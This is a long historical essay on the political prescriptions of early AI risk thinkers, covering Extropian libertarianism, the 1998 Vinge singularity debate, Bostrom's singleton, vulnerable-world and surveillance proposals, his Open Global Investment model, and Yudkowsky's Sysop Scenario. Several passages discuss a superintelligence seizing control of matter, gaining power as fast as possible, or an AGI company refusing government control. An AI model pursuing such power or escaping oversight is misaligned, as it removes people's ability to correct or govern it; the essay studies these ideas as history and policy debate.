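# The Political Prescriptions of Early AI Risk Thinkers, from World Government to Markets

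## Who the early AI risk thinkers were and how to compare their politics

Artificial intelligence (AI) risk is the chance that machines more capable than people will do humanity lasting or fatal harm. In his 2012 timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran one of the first AI risk institutes, traced the worry to Samuel Butler, the English writer who in 1863 urged people to destroy every machine before machines came to rule them. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism that later writers adopted, in which a machine good enough at design could design a better machine, which could design a still better one, and so on. Good later called this an "intelligence explosion".

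Only a few people later argued at length about what to do. Their work runs roughly from 1986, when the engineer Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, to 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than humans in almost every field. The people in this circle thought such minds were possible and mattered more than almost anything else, but they disagreed about who should govern the world that built them. Some wanted a world authority or a benevolent machine in charge, some wanted democratic regulation, and others trusted markets and private defence.

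### Where they met

Most early AI risk thinkers met through transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits. Bostrom (1998) wrote in *What is Transhumanism?* that practically all political thinking treated human nature as fixed, an assumption transhumanists rejected.

In 1988 two students at the University of Southern California, Max More and Tom W. Bell, started a magazine called *Extropy*, a word they meant as the opposite of entropy. A mailing list followed in 1991 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. The Extropians were mostly libertarians, who wanted to protect individual liberty and property and to make the state very small or abolish it. In *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier distinguish two camps: minarchists, who would keep a minimal state for jobs such as policing, and anarcho-capitalists, who would hand even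 police and defence to private firms working under contract. They place most Extropians in the second camp. More scorned political organisations of every kind, including libertarian parties. His politics later shifted, and *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, by Bostrom, records that he replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society" in the movement's principles.

The list also drew in people who did not share the creed. Robin Hanson, an economist who had earlier worked on AI at Lockheed and NASA, joined at the start. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American teenager, joined in the mid-1990s. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough 2025) counts Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Drexler and the Swedish neuroscientist Anders Sandberg all as Extropians. That label is fair because they all took part in Extropian discussions, but it is a misleading guide to their politics.

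In early 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association to serve transhumanists "across the political spectrum". They also wanted academic respectability, which the Extropians had cared little about. James Hughes, a sociologist of the democratic left, became its secretary a few years later and organised it into a body of about 3,000 members.

In July 2000 Yudkowsky formed the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to work on AI full time. For years the institute was little more than Yudkowsky and his writing. He also started a mailing list, SL4, around the time he formed the institute. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who later proposed a machine guardian of his own, joined the debate there.

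The subject gained an academic home at Oxford in Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, gave the university more than £70 million in 2005, and a small part of it funded the institute. According to Ough, that was enough for a few people for three years. Bostrom hired Sandberg, and later Drexler. In November 2006 the institute helped start a group blog, *Overcoming Bias*, where Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote. According to Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), it became Hanson's personal blog and gave rise to LessWrong, the forum where much of the later argument about AI took place. The institute closed in April 2024.

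### The 1998 argument about the singularity

In 1998 many of these people criticised Vernor Vinge's idea of the singularity in the same discussion. Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, had written in 1993 that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this event the singularity, partly because he thought nobody could see past it. Hanson invited 34 people to comment for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen people commented, including Hanson himself, Bostrom, More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky. Vinge replied to them, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join in on the Extropians mailing list. Drexler and Good were invited but did not comment.

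Much of the exchange was about what people now call takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts days or months, a slow one years or decades. Yudkowsky's view was at the fast extreme: he wrote that once an AI could rewrite itself, the rest might take a fraction of a second. He added that his first allegiance was to the singularity and not to humanity, and that nobody should try to control an AI except with truthful logic. By 2001 he was writing at length about how to make an AI friendly to people, so the comment reflects little more than an earlier stage in his thinking.

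Hanson, answering as an economist, argued that if engineers make the easiest improvements to intelligence first, each further improvement gets harder, and a smarter engineer need not improve itself any faster. He noted that IQ scores had risen for a century without accelerating. Moore's law, the regular doubling in the number of components on a chip, had not sped up either, though computer tools had made chip designers much more productive. He also argued that faster thinking by itself would not raise the rate of growth, because it would cut some production costs only once and so produce a single jump in world output. He did expect growth to become much faster eventually. In a paper for the *Journal of Transhumanism* that June, which appears in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, he read historical trends as pointing to a switch to faster growth in roughly a century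 and a half.

Max More reached a similar conclusion by considering institutions. He argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of slower people and firms, so he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity".

Sandberg's contribution bears most directly on politics. He asked whether any technology could give its first owner practically unlimited power over everybody else, and he listed the conditions. The technology would have to be impossible to stop, either with other technologies or with simple measures such as hiding. Its owner would need a long enough lead to prevent anyone from developing a rival technology, the ability to detect attempts to do so, and the willingness to use the technology even against desperate opponents who might hit back irrationally. Nuclear weapons did not meet these conditions, because the United States could not control their development worldwide.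 Sandberg thought superintelligence would probably not meet them either, since competing groups and early prototypes would exist well before any finished system.

Bostrom leaned the other way, though only in an aside. He wrote that economics would help predict the behaviour of independent agents if several competed after the singularity, but he suspected there might not be several. He cared more about the values of whoever built the first superintelligence. He expected that, barring a serious mistake, the machine would share those values and have the power to remake the world to fit them.

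Others stated their politics more openly. Alexander Chislenko, who was designing an economy of software agents, hoped for "a free-market Society of Mind" and feared a "super-Borg", a single merged intelligence. The novelist David Brin warned that suspicion of authority, taken to an extreme, might pull Western civilisation apart. Vinge still expected a very fast transition, but he hoped for a slow one, which he called far safer. In his grimmest scenario, two states raced in secret to build a superintelligence, spying on each other and taking greater risks as the race neared its end.

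The future advocates of central order and of decentralised order were responding to one another in 1998, partly on a libertarian mailing list, and they disagreed at least as much about economics and engineering as about government. Anyone who expected a single project to race ahead had reason to ask who controlled it, while someone who expected advances to spread through trade could leave a good deal to existing institutions. It is harder to tell whether these expectations shaped their politics or the reverse, since a person who already likes markets may find it easy to believe that technology spreads. The exchange shows that the two sides talked, but it is little evidence of how large either one was, because Hanson chose the participants.

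### The claim that the field was libertarian

Critics give a simpler account, in which the early field was libertarian and its politics shaped its worries, so that it feared runaway machines but neglected corporate power, inequality, and other harms that governments might remedy. Hughes (2002) made an early version of this argument from inside the transhumanist movement. In *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, he blamed "elitist, male, American libertarianism" for the weakness of transhumanist answers on equity and safety. The argument combines a claim about what people believed with a claim about why they worried as they did, and it could easily hold for More but not for Bostrom.

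### How many decide, and how much they decide

Testing the claim requires a finer measure than "libertarian" or "statist", because those labels conflate how many decision-makers are at the top of the world order with how much they decide.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and to control major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Because the term concerns only the number of agencies at the top, it covers a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful machine, and a moral code that spread everywhere and enforced itself. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. The alternative is a multipolar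 world, in which several independent powers remain and none can overrule the rest.

The definition of a singleton doesn't require it to be intrusive. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that people would hardly notice, one that guarantees security or performs a few other "minimal governmental tasks" while they pursue their own ends. A single authority that enforced personal rights across the planet and did nothing else would be as centralized as possible in number, but its scope would be close to what a minarchist wants. The opposite combination is familiar from history, with many sovereign states each regulating their subjects' work, speech and religion.

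A libertarian could still object to the minimal singleton because it would have the power to tax, even if it never used that power, and because nobody could leave for a competitor. Anarcho-capitalists would have to reject it outright, since they want competing businesses to provide protection.

*"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales* (Taillandier 2021) distinguishes Promethean, spontaneous and scalar conceptions of the posthuman future. This distinction is more useful for comparing these thinkers' ideas of historical change than their ideas of government. The table below sorts them by number and scope instead. The placements are rough, and if a thinker's views changed, a date shows which period the placement covers.

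| Thinker | How many decide at the top | How much the top decides | Basis for the placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | One, or states acting closely together | Threats to humanity's survival and problems of global coordination; much else can vary | Recommendation and forecast |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) | One machine | Left open; it depends on what humanity would want on reflection | Design proposal |
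| Ben Goertzel (2012) | One machine, for a limited time | Dangerous technology, with wide surveillance | Tentative proposal |
| James Hughes | Many democratic states, with stronger international bodies | A great deal, including safety rules and fair access | Recommendation |
| Robin Hanson | Many | Little beyond property and contract | Mostly forecast |
| Eric Drexler (1986) | Many, with democracies cooperating on defence | Chiefly protection against dangerous technology | Recommendation |
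| Max More and Tom W. Bell (around 1990) | No common authority; communities based on consent | Almost nothing | Personal creed |

Vinge is absent because in this debate he mostly described what he expected.

### Four kinds of evidence

Thinkers may forecast outcomes they dread. In 1966 C. Maxwell Cade argued that nations would have to hand their decisions to machines or be dominated by nations that had, until one dictatorship ruled the whole Earth, an outcome he clearly did not want. Bostrom explicitly separates his forecast from his judgement of the outcome. He thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, but he says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. One thinker's forecast can also support another's recommendation. Hanson built a model in which rival colonists burn up the resources of space unless a single authority restrains them. Bostrom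 cites it as a reason to favour a good kind of singleton, but this does not make Hanson an advocate of world government.

A recommendation is the most direct evidence of what a thinker wanted done, but we need to know when they made it and under what conditions it applied. For example, someone who would accept a world authority only to prevent extinction has not endorsed a world government that runs roads and schools.

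Personal political beliefs are a weaker guide. They show how a person is inclined to judge, but people make exceptions when a danger seems grave enough, and they change their minds, as More did. Also, not every argument by a libertarian depends on libertarianism. More's 1998 case against a sudden singularity relied on how long businesses had used computers before productivity visibly improved.

A funder's politics is even weaker evidence of what the recipient believed. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and a libertarian, gave the Singularity Institute $100,000 in February 2006. By then Yudkowsky had been publishing plans for a friendly superintelligence for about five years, so the gift cannot explain those plans, though it may have helped him continue them. Money does influence what people work on. Sandberg recalls that in the early years at Oxford the staff sometimes took on less relevant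 research to pay the bills. Their first major project, on the ethics of human enhancement, ran from 2006 to 2008 on a European Union grant, but the grant is no reason to think they shared the EU's politics.

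## Nick Bostrom's case for global governance and preventive surveillance

Nick Bostrom has argued since the early 2000s that a world of independent states may be unable to survive its own technology. Each state can act sensibly from its own point of view, and together they can still cause a disaster that none of them wanted. A single authority able to bind everyone could prevent this. In 2019 he added that no government can reliably stop every individual who wants to kill on a vast scale, and that some future invention might make such killing easy.

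Bostrom's remedies vary widely. In 2002 he defended pre-emptive force against a state that refused to regulate a deadly technology. In 2025 he suggested that ordinary companies, with shareholders around the world, might be the best realistic choice to build advanced AI.

### What a single authority could solve

A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. Because it can take many forms, Bostrom's case for it rests on an ability he thinks they all share, solving global coordination problems, in which everybody would gain from restraint but nobody can trust the others to show it. His 2005 note lists four such problems. Arms races may end in extinction, and they are expensive even without war. A race to colonise space could burn up the resources the colonists were after, as Hanson's model predicts. Evolution under competition might push humanity's descendants towards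 lives that nobody would choose. Finally, one state, group or person might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else or to seize enormous wealth.

The last of these complicates Bostrom's case, because a group with a decisive lead might itself become the singleton. He acknowledged this but answered that an existing authority could have shared the benefits more fairly, so the argument supports creating a good singleton early, not accepting whichever group wins.

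Bostrom acknowledged the drawbacks of a singleton. A state that goes bad today faces pressure from outside. Rivals overtake it, neighbours intervene, its people emigrate, foreign ideas and inventions reach it, and its reformers can point to happier countries. A bad singleton would face none of this, and Bostrom thought that with good enough surveillance and mind control it might last forever. He suggested that a good singleton could reduce the danger by keeping a variety of societies within it, but this offers no protection against a bad one, which would have no reason to preserve the variety.

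Bostrom nevertheless thought a singleton more likely than not to form eventually. He pointed to the progression from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. He expected surveillance, lie detection and AI to make central control easier, though cryptography might make it harder. A great catastrophe could also create the political will, as the two world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations. The historical trend is less clear than he made it sound, because the number of independent states grew alongside international bodies. Empires broke up during the twentieth century, and the United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 193.

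### Force and agreement

The 2005 note gave little guidance on how to bring about a singleton, beyond warning that force could be costly and dangerous. Bostrom had already considered force in *Existential Risks* (2002), an essay on threats to humanity's survival. He imagined that a laboratory had built a machine for assembling objects atom by atom, that self-copying weapons would be easier to make with it than defences against them, and that other laboratories would soon catch up. He wanted states to restrict and monitor the technology until defences were ready. If persuasion and pressure failed to make a country join, he thought a powerful state or coalition should use force, pre-emptively if necessary, because preventing the destruction of humanity overrode national sovereignty. The attackers should do no more than the danger required, and they might owe compensation to the people of the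 country they attacked.

This was Bostrom's most forceful recommendation in the early period, and he limited it to cases in which inaction would very probably lead to extinction or something comparable. The rule depends on the judgement of the governments that apply it, since a state that wrongly believed it faced such a case could start a needless war.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom put more weight on agreement. He argued that if several powers remained after advanced AI arrived, a treaty between them could avert wars and arms races and open up the resources of space. He was more worried about the period before that, when several teams might be racing to build the first superintelligence. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to the book's pages on collaboration, describes his model of the race. Each team's performance equals its capability minus a penalty for the safety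 precautions it takes, so a team that takes more care is more likely to lose. As a correction, the guide adds that teams also have a reason to take precautions, because the winner has to live in the world its machine creates. Without that reason, no team would take any, even if it had no rivals. Competition should therefore lead to less safety than people would want, though not usually to none.

Bostrom argued that collaboration on superintelligence would weaken the pressure to cut corners, slow progress, spread ideas about safety and allow a fairer division of the gains. He thought it best to start early, while nobody knew who would come out ahead, but he saw how hard a joint project would be. It might have to work in almost complete isolation to keep its results from leaking. For the time being he proposed a "common good principle", with no means of enforcement, under which people should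 build superintelligence only for everyone's benefit and in keeping with widely shared ethical ideals.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, replied that many of these proposals assume AI will improve quickly once researchers get close. A secretive international effort makes much less sense if building AI is long, incremental work. He also doubted that safety always slows a company down, since customers may prefer safe products. His first objection is more damaging because it means Bostrom's political proposals in 2014 depended on a forecast of how quickly AI would improve.

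Enforcement would be different if one country were already far ahead. In *Superintelligent takeover*, a magazine article based on the book's fifth chapter, Walker compares such a country with the United States in the late 1940s, which had a monopoly on nuclear weapons but did not use it to take over the world. He imagines the leading country persuading the others to give up their own AI under a new version of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. He attributes the restraint of the 1940s to human scruples and warns that a dominant AI might have few.

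### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom extends the argument to invention in general, which he compares to drawing balls from an urn. Nearly all the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that humanity has not drawn one yet to luck, and humanity cannot put a ball back once it is drawn.

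Bostrom illustrates the idea with an altered history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. Bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but Bostrom supposes that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Szilard could not keep this secret for long, because other physicists would have the same idea, and he could not persuade them to keep quiet without explaining the reason. A government might close every physics department, but the dismissed researchers would wonder why, and some would work it out. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, after a few cities were destroyed, the state might confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute people on the spot for possessing the wrong materials.

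The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade. He set the threshold below extinction because many people who distrust world government or surveillance would still accept them to prevent disasters on that scale.

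The default condition is Bostrom's description of the present world, and it has three features:

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people well enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way of solving coordination problems when states think their vital security is at stake.
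- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many pursue money, power or convenience, and a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. The hypothesis is hard to refute, because even after a thousand harmless inventions the next one might be the black ball. The safe record so far therefore cannot settle how much weight the hypothesis deserves, and most of the case for it comes from imagined variations on real technologies.

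### Four ways to be vulnerable

Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability, and they call for different remedies.

| Bostrom's label | What goes wrong | His illustration | Most relevant remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 0 | A technology causes devastation by accident, though its users coordinated properly and thought it worth using | A physics experiment that converts the planet into strange matter | More caution, by everyone able to use it |
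| Type 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing in every country |
| Type 2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to use devastating weapons | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate | Global governance |
| Type 2b | Very many actors each gain by doing slight damage, which adds up | Global warming of 15 or 20 degrees | Global governance, with ordinary enforcement inside states |

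Whether a weapon in private hands threatens civilisation depends on how easy it is to make and how much harm each use does. If five moderately skilled people could build one crude nuclear device in a year, most cities would probably survive. If such a group could instead make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

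Powerful states pose a different problem because they could cause a catastrophe without unusual malice. During the Cold War, submarines discouraged a nuclear first strike because neither side could expect to destroy all of the other's. If submarines had been easy to track, each side would have had reason to fear an attack and to strike first. Bostrom notes that AI could create a similar problem if a leading developer had to choose between launching a system before it was safe and losing to a more reckless competitor.

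Bostrom's example of plain miscalculation is the American Castle Bravo test of 1954. Scientists expected a yield of about 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the actual yield was 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. In 1942, Edward Teller had suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues calculated that it would not. Bostrom argues that people were lucky that the calculation they got wrong was the one about Castle Bravo's yield and not the one about the atmosphere.

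### The four possible responses

Under Bostrom's hypothesis, devastation follows if technology keeps advancing and the default condition persists. So people could avoid this in four ways, by restricting technology, changing human motives, policing individuals far more effectively, or governing the world more effectively. Bostrom thinks the first two can help only at the margins.

Stopping all invention would require something close to a worldwide end to creative work, and Bostrom regards permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe in itself. He instead favours "differential technological development", a principle he stated in 2002, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For instance, he would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power is not worth making bombs easier to build. Such choices are impossible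 if nobody can tell anything about a technology in advance. He therefore revises his metaphor of invention as drawing balls from an urn, where a ball's colour represents how harmful the technology is, by giving the balls textures that hint at their colour. If people can tell more about a technology before they develop it, they can do more with selective restrictions and have less need to watch everybody.

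Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation would reduce the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether a new weapon would require one such person, a hundred or ten thousand, and he treats each tenfold step as about equally likely. Halving the number of willing destroyers helps only if the number required lies between half the original total and the full total. That interval covers about 0.3 of a tenfold step, so halving lowers the chance of disaster by about ten percentage points if the uncertainty spans three steps, and by about five if it spans six.

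Greater altruism would also do little to prevent slow, collective damage. Bostrom guesses that half the world's population would take a harmful action to save less than 1 per cent of their income. If people became twice as unselfish, the gain needed to tempt them would rise from 1 to 2 per cent, which would prevent disaster only when the actual gain fell between those figures.

### The freedom tag

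To show what extremely effective policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. Its cameras and microphones point in all directions and send encrypted video and sound to computers that classify what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" in a monitoring station examines the feed and can question the wearer or send police or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can see them, which includes most places indoors. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide names and faces until an investigation needs them, and AI and human supervisors watch the officers. Bostrom chose the tag's Orwellian name to remind readers of all the ways a government might use such a device.

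Bostrom calculated that governments could monitor the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the price fell to about US$140 per person per year, but he did not estimate what the system would actually cost. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that price comes to about $1.1 trillion a year, which is below 1 per cent of world GDP adjusted for price differences between countries and slightly above it at market exchange rates. He thought the system might even save money by nearly eliminating many crimes. His calculation leaves out what people would lose by living under constant observation, which is the main reason to object.

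Surveillance inside states would not stop them from attacking one another, and it might make them more dangerous, since governments with tight control at home have fought the bloodiest wars. Bostrom's answer is a global authority that could prohibit the weapons and inspect for them. He points out that the nuclear powers accepted for decades that they were in danger but still failed to disarm, because no one could enforce a treaty.

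The two remedies also depend on each other. If one person could release a pathogen that killed billions, a single country without adequate surveillance would endanger all the rest, so a liberal democracy could not opt out. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, even if it is otherwise well governed and refuses surveillance because its constitution protects privacy.

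The argument also doesn't require the global authority to be democratic. Bostrom says a single superpower that could impose a solution in an emergency would suffice in principle. He thinks a legitimate institution may be preferable, but for reasons separate from the hypothesis.

### What Bostrom recommends and what he leaves open

Some of the 2019 paper's advice is straightforward and doesn't require a world government or making everyone wear a camera. Bostrom recommends that governments and laboratories track dangerous biological materials, check the backgrounds of people who work with them, improve protection for whistleblowers and strengthen the treaty against biological weapons. He would rather have a few closely monitored companies sell synthetic DNA than let anyone buy a machine to make it.

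He is more guarded about the larger measures, stronger surveillance and global governance. He says the hypothesis gives a reason to want them, with a strength roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability, but he does not judge whether they would be desirable overall. He acknowledges that surveillance could entrench despots and punish harmless eccentricity, and that a captured world government might end political progress permanently, but he says little about how to weigh these dangers because he considers them well known. He predicts that after the loss of a few great cities, a frightened public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, but does not propose it.

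Readers disagree about how much weight to give this caution. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay critical of the paper, told the essay's author that they were not really disagreeing with Bostrom. The author replied by quoting Bostrom's summary, which says that a general capacity to deal with easily made weapons of mass destruction would require ubiquitous real-time surveillance of the whole world. If one assumes that the urn contains such a weapon, the author argued, Bostrom is explicitly advocating this surveillance. But Bostrom does not say that general protection would justify the measures it requires, so a person could accept every step of his reasoning and still prefer to live with the risk.

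The "if" in Bostrom's argument gives less protection than it seems to, because governments would have to decide on surveillance before they knew whether the danger was real. He warns that a blogger might publish a recipe for mass destruction, leaving only hours or days to respond, whereas a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism" and suggests safeguards, such as requiring several independent parties to approve each use. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in a panic. Governments would pay for the system and risk its abuse whether or not a black ball ever turned up.

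Bostrom defines technology broadly enough to include institutions and ideologies, so by his own definition a worldwide surveillance system could itself be a black ball. He comes close to saying so in a note about rulers who kill much of their own population once an AI police force can suppress any revolt. He replies that such rulers would often have less reason to kill, since they would be secure and very rich. This is weak reassurance, because the system is meant to prevent rare acts by people with abnormal motives, and a ruler could be such a person.

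### Open Global Investment

Before the 2019 paper, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) identified what would be politically distinctive about superintelligence in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, and derived from it considerations that deserve extra weight in long-term policy. Bostrom (2025) proposed a more concrete model in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. One or more companies would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, and people and governments worldwide would be free to buy their shares.

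Bostrom's most detailed example is a single American company. Foreigners may invest in it, including governments that America regards as rivals, perhaps up to a limit of 20 per cent for any one country. Different classes of share carry one, ten or a thousand votes. The American government can still regulate the company, block the release of an unsafe product or halt its research, but it promises not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or make foreigners sell their shares. To make the promise credible, the company could put data centres in several countries. It could design them to run only while enough countries kept sending coded approval, so that a large group of countries could shut them down by withholding approval if the American government broke its promise.

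Bostrom has three reasons for preferring this model. Property and company law are old and well tested, unlike any new institution for AGI. Wide ownership would give powerful people at home and abroad a personal stake in protecting the company's independence, and would let rival countries share in the gains without racing. Governments could also adopt the model quickly, since much of it already exists.

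He also argues that his model would be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's population. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. A project that all Americans owned equally would score about 0.96 worldwide, while he puts share ownership in general at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. The comparison favours his model more than it should, because the lower figure describes shares in all kinds of companies, and the founders and early investors of an AGI company might keep much of it. Control could be even more unequal if founders held the shares with a thousand votes each, as his example allows.

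The proposal seems far from a world authority. Bostrom now ranks a company under one country's laws above an international AGI project, at least among the options he thinks feasible. He says that an international body would be slow to set up, unattractive to those who already hold power and hard to protect from spies if it drew its staff from nearly 200 countries. He had also worried about security in 2014. In 2019 he argued that because states take decades to cooperate, they should start building stronger institutions before a danger appeared. By 2025, with AGI possibly close, similar pessimism led him to favor working with existing institutions.

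However, Bostrom has not become an advocate of free markets. He takes no position on whether there should be one AGI company or several, and he describes how a government could license a single firm, hinder its competitors and suspend antitrust law on its behalf. He welcomes international safety rules to the extent that states can agree on them. He intends the model mainly for the period before full superintelligence, after which he expects people to rethink government, perhaps with the help of superintelligent advisers. Introducing the paper on the forum LessWrong, he called the model "basically the status quo" and said he was offering it for comparison with other options, without strong conviction. The change is therefore mostly in what he thinks is achievable. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a more recent working paper that appears in a copy of his home page on Longterm Wiki, is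 about when to build superintelligence.

In the LessWrong comments on *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI*, one reader objected that the plan would legitimise a huge windfall for founders and early investors who the reader believed had made human extinction more likely. The reader had turned down a chance to invest in the AI company Anthropic for that reason. A reply defended the existing rules against retroactive confiscation and noted that governments could still tax the largest fortunes more heavily, at rates well short of 100 per cent. Such taxes would address investors' wealth better than their influence, since investors would keep their votes after paying them.

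Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that company law is a poor way to control the first AGI project if that project might grow into a world government, because nobody designed or tested company law for governing political power. A chief executive whose AGI obeyed orders could outwit the board or ignore it. Forethought therefore leans, with little confidence, towards a government-led project. Bostrom doubts that a government project would be safer. Only a few congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman, the vice president, learned of it only after Roosevelt's death. Under Bostrom's model, the company and the government would both have to consent to any major step, so that each could restrain the other. This works as long as the government can make the company obey, but an AGI company that was becoming a world government might be able to refuse.

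## A superintelligent machine as the world's guardian

Bostrom's singleton could be a machine, but he wrote mostly about governments, treaties and companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who began with the machine, expected that an AI able to rewrite itself would outgrow every human institution, probably very quickly, so that the political future would depend on the goals its makers gave it. In 2001 he described a superintelligence that would police the solar system, and in 2004 one that would work out what humanity really wanted. In 2011 Ben Goertzel proposed a weaker machine that would hold power for a limited time.

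### The Sysop Scenario

A sysop, or system operator, runs a shared computer system. In the Sysop Scenario, a friendly superintelligence does that job for the physical world. The fullest account is in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a long plan for building AI that helps people and does them no harm. The machine would take control of matter throughout the solar system and act as its operating system. People could do what they liked with the matter they owned, but an attempt to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would fail with an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy, but he wanted to show that a machine could be all-powerful without being intrusive.

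Yudkowsky argued for the scenario by criticising Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people live as software in self-governing communities called polises. Egan didn't explain why the polises stayed at peace. If weapons could beat defences, one aggressive superintelligence could swallow everyone who lacked strong enough protection, and Yudkowsky thought one would eventually turn up. If defences were stronger, the rulers of a cruel polis could create trillions of minds and torture them, and no outsider could stop them. He thought a single operating system underneath all the polises would prevent both outcomes.

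The machine would also offer each of the six billion people then alive an equal share of the solar system, or the option of staying on Earth. After that it would keep track of property. Anyone who created a new person would have to give that person enough computing power to live on, so that people could not copy themselves into poverty. This arrangement is hard to place on the usual political scale, because it starts from strict equality and then leaves people alone. A single authority would do little more than a minarchist's police force, but nobody could decline its protection. Even people who stayed on Earth and refused advanced technology would live with the machine's hidden presence, because one of them might build an AI on a home computer to torment it.

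Yudkowsky trusted a machine with this much power because he thought people abuse power for evolutionary reasons, which would not apply to a designed mind. He said his case for letting the machine gain power as fast as it could rested entirely on this claim. He also denied that programmers should choose the Sysop Scenario. He thought that if no single entity could be trusted with power, a friendly AI would see this and leave many independent civilisations in place. He had less faith in legislators and did not want Congress to write his design into law. He warned that outlawing AI research would put fringe groups and rogue states ahead, but in the 2020s he came to support an international treaty against building superintelligence.

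### Sysop versus liberty

Many Extropians disliked the idea. In March 2001 Yudkowsky had a standing challenge for them to name one concrete thing a person should be able to do but the Sysop would not allow. He did not count wanting one's nanobots "fully under my control", because that did not specify a use for them.

In a mailing list post, *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, Jim Fehlinger (2001) reasoned that to stop conspiracies, the Sysop would have to out-think any group of the people it protected, so it would have to keep growing for as long as they did, perhaps for ever. Over that time it might change in a way nobody foresaw, and unlike the people it protected, it could never retire. So he asked whether a person could leave for a separate universe beyond the Sysop's reach, whether two friends could leave together, and whether everyone could agree unanimously to go and abandon the machine.

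Yudkowsky (2001) replied two hours later under the same heading that nobody would program the machine to be a Sysop. It would be a friendly superintelligence that had decided on this arrangement and would drop it if it stopped serving people well. If a catastrophe broke the system, people could leave in a lifeboat. He did not directly say whether people could leave in ordinary times, but his argument about the cruel polis suggests that the machine would have to refuse to let them, since people who got away could torture any minds they created. Leaving is therefore a good answer to his challenge. A defender could say that nobody *should* be able to leave on those terms, but that would also restrict people who wanted to go and had no wish to hurt anybody.

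In the same message he called the scenario "my prediction", meaning that it followed from friendliness given his picture of the world and was not part of the definition of friendliness. But he was trying to build the machine whose behaviour he was forecasting, and he wrote in *Creating Friendly AI* that he thought it right for that machine to acquire the power. His forecast is therefore much closer to a recommendation than Bostrom's guess that a singleton will form one day.

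The argument started again in August, when Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute proposed the Sysop as a solution to a paradox about libertarian societies. A list member who signed himself "Reason" argued that no such society could exist, because someone would have to coerce everyone who wanted to set up a different kind. He saw the Sysop as a technological version of that enforcer. Another member, Eugene Leitl, said he preferred the Santa scenario, with reindeer and elves.

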